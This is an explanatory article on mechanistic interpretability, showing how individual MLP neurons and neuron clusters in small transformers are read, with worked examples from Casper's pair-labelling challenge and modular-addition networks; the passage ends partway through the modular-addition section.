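# Reading Individual Neurons and Neuron Clusters in Small Transformers

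## What a neuron in a transformer's MLP is, and what it means to read one

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, digits or other symbols) and gives a score to each possible next token or answer. Chatbots run on very large transformers, but to study them, researchers also train tiny ones on a single task, such as adding two numbers. Standard transformers contain MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which are made of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the model's current state and, depending on that number, adds something to the state. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), MLP layers contain two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

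Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained network computes by studying its weights and activations. Neurons are an obvious place to start, because if each neuron had one simple job, you could describe the network by listing the jobs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues had little success with this approach in language models. They found it much harder to form hypotheses about neurons than about attention heads, the other main component, and they mostly analyzed models without MLP layers.

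### From tokens to output scores

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters. This model is convenient for tracing a single computation.

The model first looks up a vector of 256 numbers for each token, the token's embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps at each position. Each of four attention heads then computes, for every position, a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of linearly transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream. Only attention moves information between positions. The MLP then acts on each position separately. Its 1,024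 neurons all take in the same 256 numbers, and each adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the residual stream. Last, the unembedding matrix turns the final residual vector into 4,096 logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts them into probabilities.

Every component only adds to the residual stream, so the logits are a sum of one term from the embedding, one from each attention head, and one from the MLP (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The MLP's term is itself a sum of one term per neuron. Deeper transformers repeat the attention and MLP steps many times before the unembedding.

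### The formula, with numbers

Write x for the residual vector that reaches the MLP. A neuron has input weights w_in, a bias b, a nonlinear function f and output weights w_out, and it does two things:

activation = f(w_in · x + b)

contribution = activation × w_out

The dot product w_in · x is large when x points in the same direction as the input weights. Adding the bias gives the pre-activation. In the simplest case, f is the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The contribution is the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream.

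In a two-dimensional residual stream, a ReLU neuron might have input weights (2, −1), bias −0.5 and output weights (0, 3). If x is (1, 2), the pre-activation is 2 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the activation is 0 and the neuron adds nothing. If x is (2, 1), the pre-activation is 4 − 1 − 0.5 = 2.5. The activation is also 2.5, so the neuron adds 2.5 × (0, 3) = (0, 7.5) and the residual vector becomes (2, 8.5). The activation is the same for (3, 3), because the step from (2, 1) to (3, 3) is perpendicular to the neuron's input weights.

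Many language models replace ReLU with GELU, a smooth version that multiplies the pre-activation by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. At a pre-activation of −0.5, GELU gives about −0.15 instead of 0. Newer models often use gated neurons, which have two sets of input weights and multiply the two results, as in Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x), where Swish is another smoothed ReLU. The product can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive.

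### A flat boundary with a ragged outline

The example neuron is active exactly where 2x₁ − x₂ exceeds 0.5. That condition draws a straight line across the plane, with the neuron on along one side and off along the other. In 256 dimensions the line becomes a flat 255-dimensional boundary, and the response region of any ReLU neuron is everything on one side of it: a half-space. (Most transformers normalize the residual vector before the MLP, in which case the half-space lies in the space of normalized vectors. The model of Turner and colleagues has neither normalization nor biases, so there the boundaries all pass through the origin.)

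A model's inputs are tokens, and the embedding affects which tokens fall in the neuron's region. Suppose the tokens are the digits 0 to 4, with embeddings (1, 2), (2, 1), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), and ignore attention. The example neuron's pre-activations are then −0.5, 2.5, −1.5, 1.5 and −0.5. It fires only on 1 and 3, so someone who saw just the activations might conclude that it detects odd numbers. But this pattern arises because the embedding puts 1 and 3 on one side of a line and the other digits on the other side, and the neuron's weights alone contain nothing about oddness. In a trained model, such an arrangement may well be useful, since training adjusts the embedding and the neuron together, but explaining it then requires both.

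Attention makes a token's effect on a neuron depend on the rest of the sequence. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues expand the pre-activation in a one-layer model (ignoring biases and normalization) into a direct term, which depends only on the current token, plus a term for each attention head. In a head's term, every token that the head attends to contributes a fixed amount multiplied by its attention weight. The attention weights depend on which tokens are present, so a token at a given position can have a large effect on the neuron in one sequence and little in another, rather than the set effect it would have if the weights were constant. A flat boundary in the residual stream can therefore appear as curves, stripes or scattered islands on a grid of input tokens.

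### Four things that "reading a neuron" can mean

A claim to have understood a neuron may rest on an answer to any of these questions:

- When does it fire? Run the model on many inputs and record the activations.
- Which weights make it fire? Trace the pre-activation back through the input weights to the embeddings and attention heads that supply it.
- What does it write? Inspect the output weights, for instance by multiplying them with the unembedding to see which tokens' scores go up.
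- Does the model's output depend on it? Change the activation and see whether the answer changes.

Most published work seems to study what makes a neuron fire. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), who describe a tool for inspecting gated neurons in *GLUScope*, call these studies input-centred and think they are possibly the most common kind. Output-centred studies look at a neuron's effect, and rarer studies compare input with output.

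Predicting a neuron's activations from its weights can go wrong, as it did for a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open language model. Its output weights closely match the direction that raises the score of "again", and both sets of input weights match the opposite direction. Because the two sets are so similar, Gerstner and Schütze expected the resulting values, the gate and the other input, to share a sign on most inputs, which would make the activation positive. But when they ran the model on about 20 million tokens of text, the gate was positive and the other input negative in 67.7 per cent of cases. This made the activation negative, typically before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The gate and the other input were both negative in 17 per cent of cases, and these were the ones that fitted "again". These proportions could not have been worked out from the weights alone.

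Weights can also mislead because the same input can reach a neuron by more than one path. Turner and colleagues trained a wider substitute for their model's MLP and examined one of its units, which fires strongly only on line breaks inside repetitive blocks of program code. The largest positive direct weights into this unit came from position, and the line-break token's weight was unremarkable, so someone reading only those weights would have called the unit a position detector. But position also reached the unit through attention, with nearly the opposite effect, and the two contributions summed to nearly a constant.

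Knowing when a neuron fires reveals little about what it writes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues noticed neurons whose output weights point in almost exactly the opposite direction to their input weights. Such a neuron fires when a certain direction is present in the residual stream and then subtracts that direction, which may clear space for later layers. Labelling the neuron only by what activates it would miss this subtraction.

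A large contribution can also have no effect on the model's output probabilities. At x = (2, 1), the example neuron adds (0, 7.5). If the model chooses between two tokens with unembedding vectors (1, 1) and (0, 1), their scores are 10.5 and 8.5 with the neuron and 3 and 1 without it. The gap is 2 either way, and softmax depends only on gaps, so the probabilities do not change. If the first token's vector is (1, 0) instead, the same activation changes which token scores higher. The scores are then 2 and 8.5 with the neuron, and 2 and 1 without it.

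### Ablation, and what goes in the gap

The usual test of dependence is ablation, which means replacing a component's value and measuring the change in the output. Zero ablation replaces the value with 0, mean ablation uses the average over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation uses the component's value on some other input. If the example neuron has activation 0 on half of the reference inputs and 2.5 on the rest, then at x = (2, 1) zero ablation removes its contribution of (0, 7.5) and mean ablation reduces it to (0, 3.75). Resample ablation removes the contribution or leaves it unchanged, depending on which input is drawn. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) also tests replacing the activation with the neuron's most common value.

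*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is not inherently a neutral value for a component. If a neuron's activation stays between 9 and 11, the rest of the model has adapted to its nearly constant contribution, and zeroing the neuron removes that contribution along with the small variation that carries information. Mean and resample ablation remove only what varies across the reference inputs, an advantage that *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) stresses. A neuron that is silent on nearly every input has a mean close to zero, so the choice between zero and mean ablation matters less.

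An ablation result is hard to interpret unless the replacement value is reported, because experiments disagree about which replacement is more damaging. In image networks trained on CIFAR-10, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found zero ablation significantly less damaging than mean ablation. In a transformer, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive, since more attention heads and MLPs had to be kept to preserve performance. The effect of the replacement also depends on the kind of experiment. When *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) removed the components its method had identified as necessary for a prediction, the three replacements agreed to within seven points. When it kept only those components and replaced all the others, the prediction survived in 33 per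 cent of cases with zeros and in 3 per cent with resampled values. Zeroing everything else had also removed the components that pushed against the answer.

### Features, and why neurons might or might not match them

Researchers hope to find a feature in a neuron, but "feature" has no agreed definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three. The first, "any function of the input", includes arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. The second, "a property that humans understand", excludes anything a model has discovered and people have not. They loosely settle on the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admit that this is slightly circular. For most purposes, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents, whether or not any single neuron stands for it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues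 think of each feature as a direction in activation space, with the feature's strength as the distance along it.

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Whether features are unrelated is a human judgement, which can be wrong. A comment under the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and is studying a direction that tracks entropy. The researcher sees it rise both when a system warms up and when two gases mix, and wrongly concludes that it must be polysemantic.

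The nonlinearity gives some reason to expect features to line up with neurons, because it treats the neuron axes differently from all other directions. For example, ReLU turns the vector (3, −1) into (3, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes roughly (2.8, 1.4), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating it back returns (3, −1). Interpretability researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis, and the neurons of an MLP layer form one. This encourages features to align with neurons but does not guarantee it. The residual stream has no privileged basis, since rotating it, and every matrix that connects to it to match, would give a model with identical behaviour. Asking what the 17th number of the residual stream means is therefore not sensible in the way that asking about the 17th neuron is.

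However, a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Only n directions can be mutually perpendicular in n dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent many extra features with some interference, meaning that one active feature looks like faint traces of others. The interference does little harm when features are sparse, with few present at once. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one. Polysemanticity is observed in neurons, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause, so finding polysemantic neurons doesn't establish superposition. The LessWrong essay lists ways polysemanticity can arise without it.

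### Why small transformers

A model that takes two numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 possible inputs. A laptop can run all of them and completely record a neuron's activations. A model with few layers can still have too many inputs to run. The one-layer language model of Turner and colleagues accepts sequences of 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096. The number of possible sequences has about 3,700 digits, so a researcher can only sample them.

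In a model trained on arithmetic or a board game, the researcher also knows the right answer for every input. A proposed role for a neuron has to fit into a procedure that produces those answers, which rules out many explanations that would sound plausible for a neuron in a language model.

A single layer also makes a neuron's effect on the logits linear, so multiplying its output weights by the unembedding gives the full effect. In a deep model, later layers transform the neuron's output again. Turner and colleagues also chose one layer because tokens and logits already have known meanings, which leaves the MLP as the only place where the right units of description are in doubt. This choice let them make measurements that would be impractical elsewhere, such as the average change in the model's error over its entire training text when they deleted one connection. The largest direct connection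 from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", even though "utions" never follows "IN" in that text.

Studying a small transformer leaves us uncertain about larger ones. Elhage, Hume and colleagues, who used networks even simpler than a one-layer transformer, wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

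## Drawing a neuron's response to every input: a transformer that labels pairs of numbers

When a model's input is a pair of numbers, a grid with one cell per pair can show a neuron's activation on every input, with colour marking the value. In 2023, two analyses of the same one-layer transformer used such grids and produced descriptions that look quite different. Missing data can't explain the difference, because both analyses covered every input.

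### A secret rule for 12,769 pairs

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, trained the transformer on a secret rule and in February 2023 challenged readers to recover it. The model takes two numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 112, followed by a third token that never changes. It outputs 0 or 1 at the third position. It has a residual stream of 128 numbers, eight attention heads, 1,024 ReLU neurons and no LayerNorm, the step that rescales the residual vector in most transformers. Casper trained it on half of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs, and it labels 98.6 per cent of all pairs correctly.

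Casper wanted a problem that the solver had not picked. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, he argues that much of the field's progress came from cherry-picked models and tasks, and may be weak evidence about harder cases. Keeping the task secret also made the challenge harder than most puzzles of its type. In Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a monthly series on toy models, solvers know the task (for example, counting the distinct symbols in a list of ten) and look only for the algorithm.

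Casper later published the rule, which builds up a number z:

1. Start with the remainder when x^1.5, rounded down, is divided by 8, and subtract 5.
2. Add 3 if x² < 200√y.
3. Subtract 2 if y² < 600√x.
4. If z is now below −3 and x + y < 133, add 5.5.

The label is 0 if z is negative and 1 otherwise. For x = 16, x^1.5 is 64, which leaves no remainder, so z starts at −5. When y is 0 or 1, only step 3 applies before step 4, so z goes to −7 and then −1.5, and the label is 0. From y = 2 to 48, steps 2 and 3 both apply, so z goes to −4 and then 1.5, and the label is 1. From y = 49 on, only step 2 applies, z ends at −2, and the label is 0.

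In a grid with x as the row and y as the column, the labels in row 16 are 0, then 1, then 0. Every row follows one of six patterns: all 0, all 1, one change in either direction, or two changes in either direction. Step 1 depends only on x and produces the grid's irregular horizontal bars. Within rows, the labels change along two curves and the straight line x + y = 133. The model's mistakes all lie near the two curves.

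### Why the maps have a simple shape

The expansion of the pre-activation by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues becomes very simple here if each head always gives the same weights to the three positions. The third token never changes, so only x and y contribute terms that vary:

pre-activation = u(x) + v(y) + b

In symbols, u(x) = Σ aₕ (w_in · Mₕ e(x)), where the sum runs over the heads, e(x) is the embedding of x, Mₕ is the linear map that head h applies, and aₕ is the head's weight on the first position. The formula for v(y) is the same with the weights on the second position, and b is the sum of the neuron's bias and all the constant terms. Since x and y each take 113 values, 227 numbers determine all 12,769 cells of the map.

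On a 4 × 4 grid with u = (0, 1, 3, 0), v = (0, 2, 0, 3) and b = −3, the pre-activations are:

| | y = 0 | y = 1 | y = 2 | y = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x = 0** | −3 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| **x = 1** | −2 | 0 | −2 | **1** |
| **x = 2** | 0 | **2** | 0 | **3** |
| **x = 3** | −3 | −1 | −3 | 0 |

ReLU leaves three active cells, (1, 3), (2, 1) and (2, 3). Row 2 is active in every column where row 1 is, and in one more. In general, the neuron fires in row x wherever v(y) exceeds −b − u(x), so a row with a larger u has a lower threshold and is active in every column where a row with a smaller u is active. Sorting the rows by u and the columns by v would therefore turn the response region into a staircase.

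The neuron therefore cannot fire on two opposite corners of a rectangle and stay silent on the other two. For rows x₁ and x₂ and columns y₁ and y₂, the pre-activations at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) add up to u(x₁) + u(x₂) + v(y₁) + v(y₂) + 2b, and those at (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁) add up to the same total. If the neuron fired on the first pair of corners and was silent on the second, this total would have to be positive and also zero or negative, which is impossible.

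Casper's rule contains such rectangles. Row 30 is labeled 0 up to y = 20 and 1 afterwards, while row 80 is labeled 1 up to y = 52 and 0 afterwards. At columns 10 and 60, the labels are therefore 0 and 1 in row 30 but 1 and 0 in row 80. No single neuron with fixed attention can reproduce this pattern.

In the real model, a head's weight on the first position is e^s(x) / (e^s(x) + e^t(y) + e^c), where s(x), t(y) and c are its scores for the three positions. This weight depends on y as well as x, so a real neuron can break the rectangle rule. It will still roughly follow the rule if the attention weights stay close to their averages.

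### Two filters and an AND

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge in about 24 working hours and described their method in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (2023). They first replaced every attention weight with its average over all pairs. This simplified model labels 92.7 per cent of the pairs correctly, compared with 98.6 per cent for the original. They took the small loss as a sign that differences in attention between pairs contribute little, and mostly analyzed the simplified model.

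Next they applied principal component analysis to the residual stream at the third position, after attention and before the MLP. This method finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The pairs labelled 0 and 1 already occupied separate areas when plotted along the top two components. Two directions, α and β, mattered for the separation, and the model outputs 1 roughly when the values along both exceed a threshold. This description reproduces 97.4 per cent of the full model's labels and 97.9 per cent of the simplified model's.

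Heimersheim and Hobbhahn call α and β filters because each, drawn as a map over all pairs, lets some through and blocks others. With attention fixed, each filter is a number for x plus a number for y, so the rectangle rule applies to each filter alone, as it does to a neuron. The rule no longer applies when a pair must pass both filters. In the rectangle from rows 30 and 80, the α filter could block only (80, 60) and the β filter only (30, 10), leaving the two cells that should be 1.

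The model needs the MLP to compute the AND. The unembedding compares two scores that are linear in the residual stream, so alone it can draw only one flat boundary, but the region where both values exceed their thresholds has a corner. One ReLU neuron is enough in principle, though the trained model uses many. If α and β now stand for the amounts by which the two values exceed their thresholds, the smaller of them is α − ReLU(α − β), which is positive exactly when both are. For α = 2 and β = −1 it gives 2 − 3 = −1, so the label is 0. For α = 2 and β = 1 it gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the label is 1.

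Each filter consists of one list of numbers for x and one for y. The lists follow no evident formula, though larger values of y tend to raise the β value. Together, the four lists match 91.5 per cent of the full model's labels. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the model had memorised the shapes on the grid rather than learned Casper's inequalities.

### Testing the filters by swapping activations

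A good match between labels doesn't establish that the model computes them in the proposed way. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn therefore used causal scrubbing, a test from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). The researcher first writes down what each part of the model should compute. Then, for each input, the researcher replaces each part's activation with its activation on a random input where it should compute the same thing, and applies ordinary resample ablation to parts that should be irrelevant. If the hypothesis is right, these swaps leave the model's behaviour intact.

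For the two filters, the hypothesis permits three kinds of swap. The residual stream has 126 other directions, and their values can come from any pair. A filter's value can come from any pair on the same side of its threshold, because only pass or block should matter. And when one filter blocks a pair, the other filter's value can come from anywhere, because the AND is already false. The scores, in per cent, were:

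| Swaps | Full model | Attention fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None (the stated ceiling) | 98.6 | 92.9 |
| The 126 other directions | 97.1 | 91.2 |
| Also values on the same side of a threshold | 94.1 | 89.1 |
| Also the filter that no longer matters | 94.1 | 88.8 |

The final step lowers the score very little, which is good evidence for the AND. Most of the loss comes from treating the filters as simple switches, and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn attribute another one or two points to keeping only two directions when a third carries some information. They describe the full-model score inconsistently, once as agreement with the model's own labels and once as accuracy against the true ones. Agreement with the model seems more likely, because a version that kept three directions scored 99.3 per cent, above the supposed ceiling of 98.6.

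Redwood Research warns that a false or incomplete hypothesis can pass the test. If two properties nearly always occur together in the data, for example, the test can't show which one a component tracks. One of the researchers who developed the method later commented that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret the scores. Here the swaps also stop at the residual stream, before the MLP, so any set of neurons that computes the same AND would get the same result. The 94.1 per cent therefore supports the filters but doesn't show what each neuron does.

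### Four neurons and their clusters

Rick Goldstein took up the neurons that summer, in *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*. He drew each neuron's activation over all pairs, multiplied by its effect on the score for 1 minus the score for 0. That effect is the dot product of the neuron's output weights with the difference between the two unembedding vectors. Red cells push the model toward 1, blue cells push it toward 0, and the neuron is silent on grey ones. He examined four neurons closely:

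| Neuron | Where it fires | Effect on the label | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 877 | The right part of some rows: roughly beyond x + y = 133 where x is large, and beyond y² = 600√x in some others | Toward 0 | Blue right |
| 397 | The left part of some rows, roughly as far as y² = 600√x | Toward 0 | Blue left |
| 632 | The right part of some rows, roughly beyond x² = 200√y | Toward 1 | Red right |
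| 78 | Whole rows, including all those where every label is 1 | Toward 1, with a lower maximum | Red all |

These outlines are noisy. Neuron 877 extends somewhat past its boundaries. In some rows, neuron 397 pushes toward 0 all the way to the wrong curve, and neuron 632 roughly cancels the excess.

Goldstein thinks the model builds each row by adding simple pieces like these. Row 16, which reads 0, 1, 0, could combine a push of +1 along the whole row with pushes of −2 on the left and right, for totals of −1, +1 and −1. A row that reads 1, 0, 1 could combine +1 everywhere, −2 from some point onward, and +2 from a later point onward.

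To explain why the neurons fire where they do, he computed what he calls extended embeddings, which are the u(x) and v(y) of the formula above, with average attention. For neurons 877 and 632, v roughly rises with y, so within a row they fire on the right. For neuron 397 it roughly falls, so the neuron fires on the left. For neuron 78 it is small and irregular, as you would expect from a neuron that ignores y. The values of u pick out the rows. Neuron 877 has some of its highest values in rows that should change from 1 to 0 at the straight line, and negative values in rows that should change from 0 to 1 at the curve y² = 600√x. (The sign of u means little by itself, since adding 5 to every u(x) and subtracting 5 from every v(y) gives the same map. The contrast between rows is what counts.)

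The formula also allows a sharper check. Along the edge of a neuron's response region the pre-activation is 0, so u(x) + v(y) must equal the constant −b. If neuron 877's edge follows x + y = 133, then u(x) + v(133 − x) should be flat across the relevant rows. Goldstein found it flatter than u(x) alone, but it looked flatter still with 134 in place of 133, and he wondered whether he was overfitting. A similar check of neuron 632 against x² = 200√y gave a rougher match, and for neuron 397 he couldn't tell whether u was rising, falling or flat. He already knew Casper's rule and used it to choose which rows to highlight, so a reader without the rule might not have seen these trends.

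Goldstein removed the other 1,020 neurons, the direct contribution of the residual stream and the MLP's output bias. He then added up the contributions of the four neurons and read a positive total as 1, which matched the full model's label on 98.7 per cent of pairs. But he chose the four deliberately, and there are about 45 billion ways to choose four neurons from 1,024. The experiment shows that these four maps contain nearly enough information to reproduce the labels, but it doesn't show that the model depends on these four neurons, since the discarded ones may carry the same information. The sum also does badly on some rows with two changes, which he describes as "quite a mess".

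Goldstein then sorted every neuron whose map reached a magnitude above 0.5 into five clusters by how the maps looked. Four are in the table, and each has many similar members. The fifth is a small group he calls red left. Their maps resemble those of the blue-left neurons, but with the opposite effect. On many inputs they push the output in the wrong direction, and his best guess is that they help with rows that change twice.

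He reports no ablation of any cluster, so the evidence for the clusters' roles is how their maps look and how well one hand-picked neuron from each of four clusters performs. If the clusters have the proposed roles, removing the blue-right cluster should move the right part of row 80 from 0 toward 1 and hardly change row 30, which should be 1 on the right anyway. If row 30 changed just as much, the clusters would be groups of neurons with similar maps but no separate roles.

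### A transformer with hand-set weights

Goldstein (2023) also tested the idea by building a transformer that works as he thought the trained one did, setting all its weights by hand (*Embedding and Transformer Synthesis*). The hand-built transformer has a 30-dimensional residual stream, 26 neurons and two attention heads. One head copies information about x to the third position, and the other does the same for y. Most of the neurons compare y with a stored cutoff for the row. In row 40, the label changes from 0 to 1 between y = 64 and y = 65, so the stored cutoff is 64.5, and a neuron that computes y − 64.5 is active exactly where the label is 1.

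The hand-set model labels all 12,769 pairs correctly, but only after a change that Goldstein had not anticipated. In rows where the label changes twice, the neurons for the middle stretch outweighed the neurons for the ends. He had to split the neurons by whether another boundary lay between their own boundary and the edge of the grid, and give those with none in between a hundred times the weight. The resulting model has eight neurons for each of the rule's three inequalities and two for rows with a single label.

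The working construction proves that the procedure can compute the rule, but the evidence that the trained model uses it was weaker. Goldstein fitted linear probes, classifiers that draw one flat boundary, to predict each model's output from its residual stream after attention. The probe was right on 85.2 per cent of pairs for the trained model and 75.5 per cent for the hand-set one. Changing how the hand-set model combined x and y raised the probe's accuracy on that model to 84.0 per cent. Goldstein became slightly less confident in his hypothesis.

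He was also surprised that 85.2 per cent was so low, given how well two directions had worked for Heimersheim and Hobbhahn. The reason is probably that they combined the two directions with an AND, which produces a region with a corner. A linear probe has only one of the two boundaries a corner needs, so it must misclassify some pairs even if the two filters are exactly right.

### One computation at two levels, or a real conflict?

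Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, give a criterion for judging this kind of disagreement. Explanations can coexist if they differ in purpose or level of abstraction. They conflict if they explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but propose different algorithms or place the algorithm in different parts of the network. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation, and found many conflicting ones that passed the usual tests perfectly. In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons, they found several algorithms for computing XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports similar non-uniqueness in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

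The two accounts of Casper's model are mostly compatible. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn describe the vector that enters the MLP, while Goldstein describes the neurons that act on it. If only the α and β directions matter, then a neuron's response region is roughly one side of a straight line in the plane they span, and a cluster is a group of neurons whose lines run in similar directions. The red and blue pieces would then be how the MLP computes the AND. Neither analysis includes this test, but it would be easy to project each neuron's input weights onto the plane and see whether the weights within a cluster point in similar directions. If they don't, the accounts are harder to reconcile.

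Heimersheim and Hobbhahn disagree with Goldstein about attention. They expected to find nothing interesting there and thought its variation was noise that the rest of the model had learned to absorb. Goldstein fixed different combinations of heads at their averages. With all eight fixed, the model kept 92.9 per cent of its original labels. Leaving head 2 free raised this to 97.1 per cent, and freeing head 4 as well raised it to 98.9 per cent. Most of the other heads made almost no difference when he freed them alone, so the variation does not look like noise spread across the heads.

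He thinks these two heads bring information about y to the third position. Classifiers trained on the residual stream there recovered x perfectly but got y right only 78 per cent of the time. If the model has only an approximate value of y, it will slightly misplace the changes within a row, which would help explain why its errors lie near the curves. Casper had noted that the original solution didn't explain these errors.

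Goldstein writes that his explanation may not be even partly correct, and that building a working model by hand could mean only that he had found a different algorithm. He adds that if his mechanism is right and the earlier one is wrong, causal scrubbing failed to catch the error. Casper, commenting on the post, found the case for Goldstein's structure compelling but called the two accounts of the process fairly different.

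### Memorized shapes or a recovered rule

Nobody recovered Casper's rule from the weights. He declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk" because Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had explained the model and argued that its weights did not contain the rule in any form they could extract. Casper concluded that the model seemed to label points by interpolating from nearby ones and had no interesting internal algorithm. He warned that if networks usually interpolate, researchers who look for neat programs inside them will often find none, and understanding a network may teach them little about the process that generated its data.

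Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not consider this a failure of interpretability. They had wanted to know what the model was doing, and they had found most of it. They also didn't expect Casper's original rule to improve their predictions of the model's behaviour. The rule does predict the model's labels slightly better, matching them on 98.6 per cent of pairs, compared with 97.4 per cent for the two directions. But it always gives the correct label, so it can't predict any of the model's mistakes. It also can't predict what happens when someone alters the residual stream.

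Memorization is a reasonable strategy for this model because of how the data is structured. Each value of x appears in about 56 training pairs, which is enough to learn whether that row is mostly 0 or mostly 1, so the model can store the irregular bars row by row without learning anything about remainders after division by 8. The cutoffs, where the label changes within a row, are harder because the chance that both cells beside a given change were in the training half is only about one in four. Otherwise, the model has to guess from other rows, where the curve is in a different place. This fits the pattern that puzzled Casper, in which the model does well on the irregular bars but makes errors along the smooth curves.

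Goldstein later suggested that the model might use both a coherent algorithm and interpolation, combining pieces of rows in an orderly way and placing the cutoffs by interpolation. This seems to me the best reading of the evidence so far, since even his neurons rely on lists of values for x and y that only roughly rise or fall, which a model that had learned the inequalities themselves would not need.

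### What a complete map settles

A complete response map can refute a description of a neuron. Suppose someone claims that neuron 877 fires exactly where x + y exceeds 133. Each cell where it fires even though x + y is 133 or less is a counterexample, and a researcher can count them all because the map includes the unusual inputs that a sample might miss.

A map of a neuron's responses can't show which of two descriptions is right if both fit every cell, such as a formula and a list of 227 numbers. It also doesn't show how the neuron affects the output. Goldstein's red-left and blue-left neurons have similar response regions but opposite effects, and he could tell them apart only because he had included the output weights. Even with those weights, a map can't show whether other neurons would compensate if one were removed, because it records only the intact model.

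Covering every input also doesn't cover every state the model can be put in. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn added random vectors to the residual stream and used their two boundaries to predict the new labels. The predictions were accurate for small vectors but quickly became inaccurate for large ones, although the boundaries had fitted nearly all of the 12,769 pairs.

The order of the rows and columns also affects what a person notices. Bars, curves and "left" or "right" parts of a row are visible because Goldstein arranged x and y by size. If a neuron responded to remainders, its map could look like noise in this order but become a solid block once someone sorted the numbers by remainder.

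## Deriving what neurons compute: modular addition

Unlike Casper's transformer, whose stored lists of numbers for x and y followed no evident formula, similar networks trained on modular addition learn lists that follow one. Researchers have used that formula to calculate what a whole group of neurons contributes to the answer.

In modular addition, a network receives two numbers a and b, each from 0 to n − 1, and must output the remainder of a + b divided by n. With n = 12, this is addition on a clock face, so 9 + 5 gives 2. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task to study grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. According to *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), their network trained on 30 per cent of the pairs and eventually answered the other 70 per cent perfectly.

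### Waves over the inputs

Nanda and colleagues found that the network's weights and activations rise and fall in waves as a or b increases. Gromov (2023) found roughly the same in the weights of a network without attention, whose neurons square their pre-activation instead of applying ReLU. Each wave has the form

cos(2πka/n + φ)

The frequency k is the number of cycles the wave completes between a = 0 and a = n. The phase φ sets where in its cycle the wave starts. For n = 12, the wave with frequency 1 and phase 0 is highest at a = 0 and lowest at a = 6. Changing the phase to −90 degrees moves the peak to a = 3. With frequency 3 and phase 0, the wave peaks at a = 0, 4 and 8.

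Write ω for 2πk/n, the angle that one step covers. Apart from its overall size, a typical neuron's pre-activation is then

cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ)

This has the same additive form as the maps of Casper's transformer, with one term for each input. If the two lists were arbitrary, describing a complete map for n = 59 would take 118 numbers, 59 for each input. When the lists are waves, it takes three: a frequency, a phase and a height.

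Waves suit this task because they repeat. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) summarizes the finding that the network's score for a candidate answer c is a sum of cos(ω(a + b − c)) over a few frequencies. Each term is largest when c is the right answer, and it doesn't matter if a + b goes past n, because that only adds whole turns to the angle. With a single frequency, though, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one. For n = 59 and frequency 12, an answer that is too large by 5 scores 0.994, while the right one scores 1. Adding the waves with frequencies 18, 21 and 22 raises the right answer's score to 4 and lowers the wrong one's to about 0.85.

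That describes the MLP's inputs and outputs. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pointed out that nobody had explained how ReLU neurons compute the outputs from the inputs. Earlier researchers had confirmed the MLP's behaviour by running every input, again using the complete response map.

### 512 neurons and four frequencies

Yip and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo n = 59. They fixed the attention weights at one half for each number, so the MLP receives an even mixture of a and b. The trained network is correct on all 3,481 pairs.

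For most of the network's neurons, a single frequency explains more than 96 per cent of the variance in the pre-activation, and a single frequency, almost always the same one, explains more than 98 per cent of the variance in the weights from the neuron to the output scores. The network uses only four main frequencies (12, 18, 21 and 22), so its neurons fall into four frequency clusters, which are groups of neurons that share a frequency. A researcher can also find the clusters by using a Fourier transform to split each neuron's response map into waves, then grouping the neurons by the frequency of their largest wave.

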